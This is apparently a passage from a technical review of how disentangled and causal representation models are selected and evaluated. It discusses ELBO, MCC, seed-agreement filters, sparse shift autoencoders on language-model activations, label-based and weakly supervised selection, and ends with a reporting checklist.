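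Without a penalty, the models did about as well as the competing methods. The right amount of penalty raised the MCC on all four data sets. In the two-factor example, however, no penalty strength made the true model the optimum when the encoder was diagonal. Noise probably explains the difference. Suppose the latents and measurements in that example also have a noise standard deviation of 0.01. The variational gap at the true factors stays at 0.223 nats, since it depends only on the ratio between the two noise levels. But the actions now move the latents by many times their noise, so a missing edge lowers the log-likelihood far more. The model in which the actions affect only r₁ is now 4.0 nats below the best log-likelihood, instead of 0.13. Any penalty between about 0.25 and 3.9 nats per edge then makes the disentangled latents the optimum.

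### Where the ELBO and the MCC part

For each data set, Lachapelle and colleagues plotted the ELBO, the MCC and the agreement between seeds against the penalty strength. They describe the result as a visible trade-off between the ELBO and the MCC. The ELBO half of this trade-off follows from the exchange argument, since with exact training the plain ELBO can't rise as a single penalty gets stronger. The MCC should rise while the penalty removes superfluous edges and fall once it removes necessary ones. So as the penalty increases from zero, the two scores should move in opposite directions until the MCC peaks, and both should fall after that.

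Lachapelle and colleagues rescaled the ELBO to lie between 0 and 1, so their plots can't show why it changes or by how much. In the low-noise version of the two-factor example, the ELBO relative to its maximum is 0 for the rotated model with four edges, −0.223 for the true model and −8.28 for a model with no edges. After rescaling, these become 1, 0.97 and 0. A reader would see a slight dip where the MCC jumps from 0.71 to 1, but couldn't tell that the likelihood was unchanged and the whole dip came from the variational gap. Separating changes in the likelihood from changes in the gap would require an estimate of log p(x) at each penalty.

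### A usual trade-off, or no pattern

Lachapelle and colleagues also give a general reason for not selecting by validation fit, which is that fit and disentanglement usually trade off. They cite the part of the large study by Locatello and colleagues that deals with model selection. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* and *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* make the same claim with the same citation. (Sébastien Lachapelle is an author of all three.)

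The cited pages don't report a usual trade-off, only the scattered correlations without a clear pattern described earlier.

Either claim is enough to reject the rule "take the highest ELBO", so the citation does not undermine Lachapelle and colleagues' decision. But the two claims have different implications for what a practitioner should do next. If better fit usually came with worse disentanglement, the ELBO would be a useful score with its sign reversed, since a rank correlation of −0.5 is as informative as one of 0.5. A practitioner could then prefer the worse-fitting of two models, as long as both fitted acceptably. If there is no pattern, the ELBO does not help unless the practitioner knows more about the data.

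Their own plots are the better evidence for a trade-off, but the plots cover only one method, on data that suit it. In the same experiments, however, Lachapelle and colleagues also tried the β-TCVAE with β from 1 to 5, and disentanglement was almost always best at β = 1. With exact training, β = 1 also gives the highest ELBO, so selecting by the ELBO would usually have been right for that method.

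### Agreement between seeds, and its failure

Their agreement score is a simplified form of UDR. At each penalty strength, they computed the MCC between the latents of every pair of seeds (ten pairs for five seeds) and took the median. This pair score is more lenient than the original. For two models with two latents each, a relative rotation of 20 degrees gives 0.94 instead of 0.69, and a rotation of 45 degrees gives 0.71 instead of 0.35. The agreement score also rates only settings, so a practitioner can't use it to choose which of the five seeds to keep.

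The agreement score rose and fell with the true MCC on three of the four data sets. The exception was the non-diagonal time data, where runs at strong penalties had very similar latents but a poor MCC. Lachapelle and colleagues noticed that the graphs of these runs had fewer than 10 edges, while the true graph has 55. They therefore excluded every penalty whose graphs averaged fewer than 10 edges and took the one with the highest agreement among the rest. With this filter, the procedure chose a reasonable penalty on all four data sets.

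They don't explain why the over-regularised runs agreed. One possibility is that a nearly empty graph no longer constrains the axes, so the diagonal encoder determines them. The latents in this data set are correlated because they share many parents, and a model that treats correlated latents as independent can learn the same wrong axes from every seed. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the non-diagonal action data, whose latents also share parents, didn't have this problem.

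### How would a practitioner know to set the filter?

Counting the edges of a learned graph requires no labels, so the filter is at least usable. Lachapelle and colleagues justify the threshold with the sparsity theorem, which requires the graph to single out every factor. They state that this is impossible with fewer edges than latents. That is true for graphs of actions but not quite right for graphs over time, where an edge from latent 1 to latent 2 can single out both, latent 1 as the only parent of latent 2 and latent 2 as the only child of latent 1. Five such edges would cover ten latents. The threshold is still justified, because the theorem also requires the mean of every latent to vary. Every latent therefore needs at least one parent, so ten latents need at least ten edges.

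So the filter follows from assumptions that someone could write down in advance. Using it on real data is harder, for several reasons.

The first is that the threshold equals the number of latents, and the experiments took that number from the true process. Someone who trained a model with 20 latents on the diagonal data would set the threshold at 20 and reject the correct graph, which has 10 edges.

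The assumptions may also fail. If no action affects some factor, the true graph can have fewer edges than latents. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* includes simulated data with random action graphs, in which each of the 100 possible edges is present with probability 10%. About 45% of such graphs have fewer than ten edges, so the filter would often exclude the true edge count. Sparsity still raised the average MCC on these data from 0.58 to 0.69 when the researchers set the number of edges to the true number.

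Finally, a minimum of ten edges is very low for a graph that should have 55. For a rough calculation, suppose the latents in the non-diagonal time data are held at their true values and observed directly. If a latent loses all of its parents, its whole variation is modelled as noise, a loss of between 4.7 and 5.0 nats however many parents it had. Keeping n parents incurs n times the penalty. At 0.75 nats per edge, the first six latents keep all their parents and the other four lose every one. The resulting graph has 21 edges, so it passes the filter with 34 edges missing. The same penalty would remove no edges on the diagonal data, where each latent has only one parent.

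Lachapelle and colleagues could see that high agreement was misleading because they also had the true MCC. Without labels, the agreement score would have looked good, but the poor fit would still have been a warning sign. Losses of almost 5 nats per latent are far larger than the differences in the variational gap that make the ELBO unreliable in the two-factor example, and they would show up on held-out data, though observation noise would reduce them somewhat. It therefore seems reasonable to use the ELBO or a likelihood estimate to discard settings where the fit has collapsed, and then to rank the rest by agreement. This would not catch a wrong set of axes that fits well and appears in every run.

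### From a penalty to a limit on edges

*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* replaces the penalty with a limit on the expected number of edges. The limit starts high enough to allow the full graph and falls steadily over the first 150,000 of 300,000 training steps, so that the model does not lose edges before its other parameters have adjusted.

A limit is easier to interpret than a penalty because someone who believes that each action affects one or two objects can express that belief as a limit, but not as a weight in nats. The limit does not make the ELBO a better selection criterion, because selecting by the training ELBO would still favour the full graph.

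The researchers again chose the limit by filtered agreement, and they now call the filter a heuristic. On three of the four data sets that allow complete disentanglement, the chosen limit gave the most accurate graph of any limit they tried. On the fourth, it did better than no limit. The chosen limit also gave the most accurate graph on three of the four data sets in a second group, where the theory predicts that some latents will stay mixed. Agreement is a harder test there, because two runs can both be as good as the theory allows and still mix those latents differently.

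They also report how much MCC can be lost by selecting for agreement. For two competing methods, the setting that UDR selected usually had a true MCC close to that of the best setting. But for SlowVAE, on time data with linear dynamics, UDR chose a setting with an MCC of 0.59 when the grid of 20 settings contained one with 0.71. Even setting the limit to the true number of edges doesn't always give the highest MCC. On random action graphs with 90% of the edges present, it gave an MCC of 0.60, compared with 0.63 for no limit.

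### Sparse shift autoencoders

The second case concerns language models. Researchers often want to find directions in a model's activations that correspond to single concepts, such as the language or the gender of a word. Adding such a direction to the activations, called steering, should change only that concept. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* describes how to learn these directions from pairs of texts. In its introductory example, one text describes a pretty pink round matte frame and the other an ugly grey round metallic one. The texts differ in three of the five concepts they involve.

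The sparse shift autoencoder takes the difference δ between the activations for the two texts. A linear encoder E maps δ to a short vector of concept changes, and a linear decoder D maps this vector back (both also have constant offsets). Training minimises the squared reconstruction error while keeping the concept changes sparse. The model has no prior, no encoder noise and no likelihood, so it has no ELBO and no variational gap. The results about what the gap rewards do not apply to it. The identifiability argument does, in an even simpler form. For any invertible matrix L,

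$$(DL)(L^{-1}E)\,\delta = DE\,\delta$$

so every disentangled solution has entangled counterparts with exactly the same reconstruction.

Sparsity distinguishes the correct solution from its rotations. Suppose the two concepts are position and size, and two texts differ only in position, by one unit. The correct vector of changes is (1, 0). After a 45-degree rotation it is (0.71, −0.71), which has two nonzero entries instead of one. The researchers prove that the method recovers the concepts up to order and scale if activations are linear in the concepts, the pairs are diverse enough, and the limit on nonzero entries equals the average number of concepts that differ in a pair. Roughly, the pairs are diverse enough if, for each concept, every other concept differs in at least one of the pairs where that concept stays the same.

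A practitioner does not know that average, but can use the reconstruction error to detect a limit that is too tight, because some pairs then need more changes than the limit allows. The error can't be used to tell the correct limit from a looser one, because both allow perfect reconstruction. In the experiments, the error was close to zero for all the sparse shift autoencoders. The researchers treat it as a check that training has not failed. They say that it is not informative about the latent structure, and that a model with a higher error may even be closer to the true concepts.

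### Choosing the sparsity level and the learning rate

The researchers limited the sum of absolute values instead of the number of nonzero entries, because gradient methods can't handle a count directly. This limit doesn't correspond to a number of concepts, so it is harder to set from prior knowledge. They chose it together with the learning rate, using the median MCC between pairs of runs from five seeds. For word pairs that differ only in language, this gave a limit of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.005. For pairs that differ in language, gender or both, it gave a limit of 0.2 and the same learning rate.

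They compared only settings with a decent reconstruction error. Slightly different settings could make the error jump while the MCC stayed acceptable, and they excluded such settings because their theory assumes nearly perfect reconstruction. So they filtered settings by reconstruction error and then ranked the rest by agreement, much as the edge filter came before agreement in the first case.

The published support for this procedure is thin, with scores for only two data sets. In one of them, only a single concept varies, so agreement can reveal unstable training or a concept split over several coordinates, but not the mixing of two concepts. The score again applies to settings, so it doesn't determine which seed to use. On a set of short biographies labeled for gender and profession, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, the selected setting had an average MCC of 0.82 with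 a spread of 0.21.

The result was also sensitive to the number of coordinates in the encoder's output. The theory assumes that this equals the number of concepts that vary. The researchers compared that case with larger encoders:

| Text pairs | Varying concepts | MCC, matching size | MCC, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 | 0.990 | 0.761 |
| Gender | 1 | 0.991 | 0.720 |
| Language and gender | 2 | 0.990 | 0.700 |
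| Two correlated language changes | 2 | 0.990 | 0.753 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 1 | 0.932 | 0.691 |

With the larger encoders, the MCC fell by 0.23 to 0.29, and the researchers could not tell whether greater entanglement was the reason. Steering nevertheless became more accurate, with the steered activations pointing closer to the direction of the target text's activations. For real text, where nobody knows how many concepts vary, the researchers made the encoder's output as large as the activation vector. Someone choosing the encoder size by its MCC with labelled concepts would have picked the smaller encoder, which was worse at steering.

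## Selecting with labels, weak supervision or a downstream task

Runs with different seeds can learn the same wrong axes, and this may not be detectable from the unlabelled data. But practitioners often have more information or can easily get it. They may be able to label a hundred images or film scenes in which only a few things change between frames, and sometimes they already know what task the representation will be used for. Each of these can help them choose a model, but each requires its own assumptions.

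### Selecting with a hundred labels

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, tested whether label-based scores can still find good models when only 100 or 1,000 images have labels. They used dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, where 100 labels cover between 0.01% and 0.5% of the images. Besides perfect labels, they tried three kinds of imperfect ones:

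- Binned labels take at most five values per factor.
- Noisy labels have a 10% chance of being random.
- Partial labels cover only two of the factors, drawn at random.

For each combination of data set, number of labels and label type, they drew five sets of labelled images. For each set, they trained 36 models (six strengths with six seeds each) with each of four methods, for a total of 23,040 models. They scored every model on the labelled images with the MIG, DCI disentanglement and the SAP score, and evaluated it on 10,000 other examples. They could not use the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores for selection, because computing them requires new images in which a chosen factor stays fixed.

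With 100 perfect labels, the MIG and DCI disentanglement correlated well with all the final disentanglement scores except Modularity. The SAP score correlated less well because computing it requires training a classifier for each factor, and one factor in Cars3D has 183 values. Binning the labels made classification easier and considerably improved the SAP score's correlations. Noisy labels weakened the correlations only a little, while labelling only some of the factors weakened them more but left them high. Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

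A simple calculation helps explain why so few labels are enough. For two independent Gaussian factors, a model rotated by 45 degrees has a correlation of 0.71 between each factor and its matched coordinate. An estimate of this correlation from 100 labels has a standard error of about 0.05, which makes the rotated model easy to distinguish from one with correlations near 1. By contrast, in the two-factor example with overlapping measurements, the ELBO is higher for the rotated model however many unlabelled images there are.

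Unlike settings carried over from another data set, labels from the target data set can also be used to grade individual runs. But labelling requires someone who knows what the factors are and can recognise them in the data.

### Selecting or training with the same labels

The labels can instead be used for training. Locatello and colleagues added a term to the objective that pushes each of the first few latent coordinates towards the label of one factor. They trained on 90% of the labelled images and used the other 10% to select a model, so with 100 labelled images they had only ten for selection.

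They then compared the two uses of labels on randomly chosen data sets and disentanglement scores. The table shows how often the model trained with labels did better than an unsupervised model selected with the MIG. For the last two columns, they scrambled the order of the training labels' values, so that small, medium and large might be labelled 2, 3 and 1.

| Method | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 100 labels, scrambled | 1,000 labels, scrambled |
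|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 53.9% | 74.2% | 33.9% | 48.0% |
| FactorVAE | 64.5% | 75.2% | 39.5% | 44.4% |
| β-TCVAE | 58.5% | 75.0% | 34.4% | 42.3% |
| DIP-VAE-I | 64.9% | 74.8% | 30.5% | 46.8% |

The standard errors are between 3 and 5 percentage points, so neither approach is clearly better for the β-VAE with 100 labels. With 1,000 labels, training with the labels is better than selecting with them for every method. The added training term assumes that the order of a factor's values is meaningful, which is reasonable for size or position but not for shape. When this assumption fails, as it does with the scrambled labels, selection is the safer use of a small set of labels. With only two factors labelled and 100 examples, the two approaches performed equally well overall.

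Labels alone were not enough. An encoder trained only on the labelled images did worse than the methods that also used unlabelled ones.

### Pairs that share some factors

Weak supervision gives information about how observations relate without giving the values of any factor. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, analysed when several forms of it guarantee disentanglement, including pairs that match on a specified factor and pairs ranked by one. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, removed the need to specify the factor. They considered pairs of images that share the values of some factors and differ in the rest, with no record of which factors changed.

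Their theorem assumes that the number k of changed factors is known and constant, that the factors are independent and continuous, and that the decoder is smooth and invertible. The set of factors shared within a pair must also vary enough that, for every factor, two pairs can have shared sets that overlap only in that factor. Any model that meets these assumptions and exactly reproduces the distribution of pairs must then be disentangled, up to the order and separate rescaling of its coordinates.

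Image pairs can distinguish the true latents from rotated ones, as a small example shows. Let position and size be independent standard Gaussians, each with its own measurement and noise of standard deviation 0.1. For single images, every rotation of the latents has the same likelihood and the same ELBO. Now suppose that exactly one factor changes in each pair, and that every candidate model must also keep exactly one latent fixed. A disc of average size moves from position −0.5 to 0.5. The true model keeps size fixed and lets position change. In the model rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates would have to change by 0.71, so one of these changes must be attributed to measurement noise. A change that large is five standard deviations from zero, and it makes the log-likelihood of this single pair 11.7 nats lower than under the true model. By comparison, the variational gap in the linear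 examples differed between sets of axes by at most about 0.5 nats per image.

Fit can therefore become informative once the data constrain the latents enough, provided the constraint still applies when the models are scored. A sparsity penalty on a graph no longer applies at that point, because the plain ELBO leaves it out. The rule that some latents must stay fixed within a pair is part of the model, so breaking it lowers the score.

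### How well the loss works as a signal

In practice k is unknown and may vary from pair to pair. The method of Locatello and colleagues, Ada-GVAE, estimates it during training:

1. Encode both images and compute, for each coordinate, the KL divergence between the two approximate posteriors.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest of these divergences.
3. Treat the coordinates below the threshold as shared, and replace their two posteriors with an average.
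4. Reconstruct both images from the result, and train on the β-VAE objective summed over the pair.

If the method averages a coordinate that changed within a pair, the reconstructions lose information. Locatello and colleagues therefore selected models by the reconstruction loss over pairs, which needs no labels. They created the pairs from five standard data sets and trained models at six strengths with ten seeds each. The table gives median scores for pairs with a random number of changed factors, next to the best median among six unsupervised methods.

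| Data set | DCI, best unsupervised | DCI, Ada-GVAE | MIG, best unsupervised | MIG, Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.304 | 0.479 | 0.180 | 0.266 |
| SmallNORB | 0.327 | 0.338 | 0.241 | 0.256 |
| Cars3D | 0.278 | 0.540 | 0.120 | 0.150 |
| Shapes3D | 0.709 | 0.946 | 0.359 | 0.562 |
| MPI3D | 0.287 | 0.401 | 0.286 | 0.284 |

The gains in DCI disentanglement are large on every data set except SmallNORB, but MIG does not improve on MPI3D. The selected models were still competitive with unsupervised models chosen using full labels.

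Locatello and colleagues also report that the training metrics correlated consistently with the disentanglement scores, and that selecting by the ELBO or the total loss would have worked as well as selecting by the reconstruction loss. In the unsupervised case, by contrast, the same kinds of metrics showed no dependable pattern. A low reconstruction loss was also associated with more accurate classifiers, fairer predictions, and faster learning on a visual reasoning task when training examples were few.

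The correlation may come partly from the choice of β, though how much is hard to say, and it may be weaker evidence about seeds trained at the same β. With exact training, the reconstruction term can't improve as β rises, so selecting by it picks the lowest β on the grid. The grid started at β = 1, which the rule chose in most cases and which was also usually the best disentangled. If the grid had included values below 1, selecting by reconstruction loss would have favoured the lowest of them, while selecting by the ELBO would still have chosen 1.

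The estimate of k can also fail to expose mixed factors. Suppose a model gives colour its own coordinate but mixes position and size at 45 degrees. When only position changes, both mixed coordinates change equally and colour's stays the same. The threshold is then half of the largest divergence, so the method treats both mixed coordinates as changed. The reconstruction loses nothing, and the loss doesn't reveal the mixing. At 20 degrees it would, because the second coordinate's divergence is only 13% of the first's and the method would wrongly average it. Locatello and colleagues note that their estimate of k is always right for a disentangled encoder, but that they have no formal guarantee for arbitrary data. The good results suggest that training seldom produces such undetected mixing on these data sets, but the theorem does not rule it out.

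Disentanglement also depended on how many factors changed within a pair. It was best when only one changed, and the results approached those of an ordinary β-VAE as more changed. GVAE, an older method that requires the differing factor to be specified, got worse when other factors had changed as well. All of these pairs, including those made from MPI3D's real photographs, came from resampling known factors. Neighbouring frames of a real video may not change in the same way.

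### Choosing for a downstream task

If the representation has a known purpose, the simplest rule is to pick the model that performs best at it. This works for that task, but it may not test whether the latent axes match the factors. A linear regression on the latents makes the same predictions after any invertible linear map of them, so with plenty of labelled data the true and rotated models in the two-factor example perform equally well on every linear prediction task. A task tests the axes only if success depends on them, as when a user needs to change one factor and leave the others alone.

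Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, state what a task needs by treating each learned coordinate, or block of coordinates, as a measurement of hidden causal variables. A measurement model specifies which of these variables each measurement should depend on. The model is causally valid for a given quantity if computing that quantity from the measurements gives the same answer as computing it from the hidden variables.

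A downstream task can require less than disentanglement. If position and size both distort the estimated effect of some treatment, an analyst has to adjust for both, but any invertible mixture of the two will do, so the rotated model would be fine. A task can also require more. If the outcome itself is hidden, recovering it up to an unknown rescaling is not enough, because its average change under treatment depends on its units.

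Yao and colleagues propose the Test-based Measurement Exclusivity score (T-MEX) to check a representation against its measurement model. For every pair of a learned coordinate and a causal variable, T-MEX tests whether the two are independent given all the other causal variables. The score is the number of test results that differ from those the measurement model implies, so 0 is best. If two coordinates should each measure a different factor, a representation rotated by 45 degrees scores 2, because each coordinate also depends on the other factor.

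In a simulation, Yao and colleagues needed to adjust for one hidden variable to estimate a treatment effect. They compared a well-trained model, an undertrained one, and a copy of the first into which they had mixed two other variables:

| Representation | T-MEX | R² with the hidden variable | Rank correlation with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Undertrained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.843 |
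| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.967 |

The mixed representation scores well on R² and rank correlation, but T-MEX detects both unwanted variables. The error in the estimated treatment effect closely tracked T-MEX. A second test used 2,400 models trained to recognise grooming in videos of ants, some of which had been exposed to a pathogen. Among models with over 80% accuracy, those with a T-MEX of 1 had significantly larger errors in the estimated effect of exposure than those with a T-MEX of 0 (p = 0.0047).

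Yao and colleagues also criticise the MCC, and their argument is partly right. The MCC is too lenient when the variables are correlated. For example, if one coordinate equals position plus half of size, and the other equals size plus half of position, the MCC is 0.99 when position and size have a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.89 when they are independent. But their claim that the MCC reaches 1 for linear mixtures of two variables is not true in general. By the definition they give, a 45-degree rotation of two independent factors has an MCC of 0.71.

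T-MEX is a way of selecting with labels, because it requires the true values of the causal variables for a sample of observations. It also requires a statement in advance of which coordinate should measure which variable. It counts violations without measuring their size, so with enough data a rotation of one degree can score as badly as one of 45 degrees. Yao and colleagues prove a bound that allows even a perfect representation an average score of 5 when there are ten coordinates, ten variables, a 5% error rate and 95% power. Comparisons between models make sense only if the models are scored with the same tests and sample sizes.

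The assumed causal structure may also be wrong. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, review the causal graphs that researchers commonly assume for CelebA's face attributes. In one, gender causes open eyes, which they consider unjustified. For both common graphs, tests showed dependence between attributes that should be independent under the graph.

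### What recent papers do

Some recent papers openly use the true factors to select models. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* calls this "oracle validation". The search tries each configuration with one seed, reruns the best three with three seeds each, and trains the winner with ten new seeds for the final results. These results show that the method, LANCA, has settings that work well, and the ten seeds show how reliable those settings are. How well LANCA would do with settings chosen without labels remains unknown.

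Oracle selection also favours methods with more settings to try. On the simulated physics data, the β-VAE had 18 combinations of learning rate and β, while LANCA had hundreds of thousands of possible settings, which the researchers sampled at random. On CANDLE, a set of rendered scenes, they selected every model by its unconfoundedness score and then reported LANCA's lead on that same score. This treats the methods alike, but the scores not used for selection are better evidence.

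Labels play a less obvious role in L-VAE, a model that learns the balance between reconstruction and the KL term during training. In *L-VAE*, Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025) used the label-based BetaVAE score on validation data to choose the batch size and number of training steps for both L-VAE and its competitors, although they present the learned balance as removing the need to tune β. On dSprites, they stopped training at 50,000 steps, where the score peaked. The reported β of 1.39 is the learned value at that point, so it also depends on the labels.

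Since every method had the same kind of help from labels, the comparison can still show which does best when labels are available, but not whether L-VAE finds a good balance without them. Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing by one measure biases the results towards it. On that measure, L-VAE tied with the β-VAE on dSprites, beat it on MPI3D and did worse on the other two data sets.

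For ordinary VAEs, reconstruction error is a poor test of disentanglement, even though it can be used to choose a single seed to report without labels. In the two-factor example with overlapping measurements, the rotated model reconstructs better than the true one. When runs differ in regularisation strength, choosing the lowest error favours weak regularisation, which increases the capacity of the latents but reduces disentanglement, according to Shi (2026) in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*.

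Shi adds a constraint that raises the entropy of each latent. On dSprites, the best configuration lowered the reconstruction error by 38%, though not all the other configurations improved. The highest FactorVAE score was 0.891, compared with 0.847 for the other β-VAE variants. The lower error is evidence only of better reconstruction. The 0.044 difference in FactorVAE score needs to be compared with the spread between seeds, which can be large on dSprites.

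### A reporting checklist

These cases suggest what a paper should report if readers are to judge its selected models:

1. State the selection rule, and fix it before computing any disentanglement scores. The rule includes the grid of settings and any filter, such as a minimum number of graph edges.
2. Show the results of all seeds at the selected setting, and mark the selected run if there is one. Give the number of settings tried for each method.
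3. Report the held-out ELBO and an estimate of log p(x) separately, with weight 1 on the KL term, and give the decoder's noise variance. Readers can then see whether a change in the ELBO comes from the fit or from the variational gap.
4. Count labels used for selection as supervision, and say how many there were and which factors they covered. This includes labels used to decide when to stop training. Locatello and colleagues argue that choosing runs by eye is supervision as well and that papers should make it explicit.
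5. Include at least one score that played no part in the selection. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed found that most studies of causal representations evaluate only some of the relevant properties, and that the scores often conflict when a study reports several.
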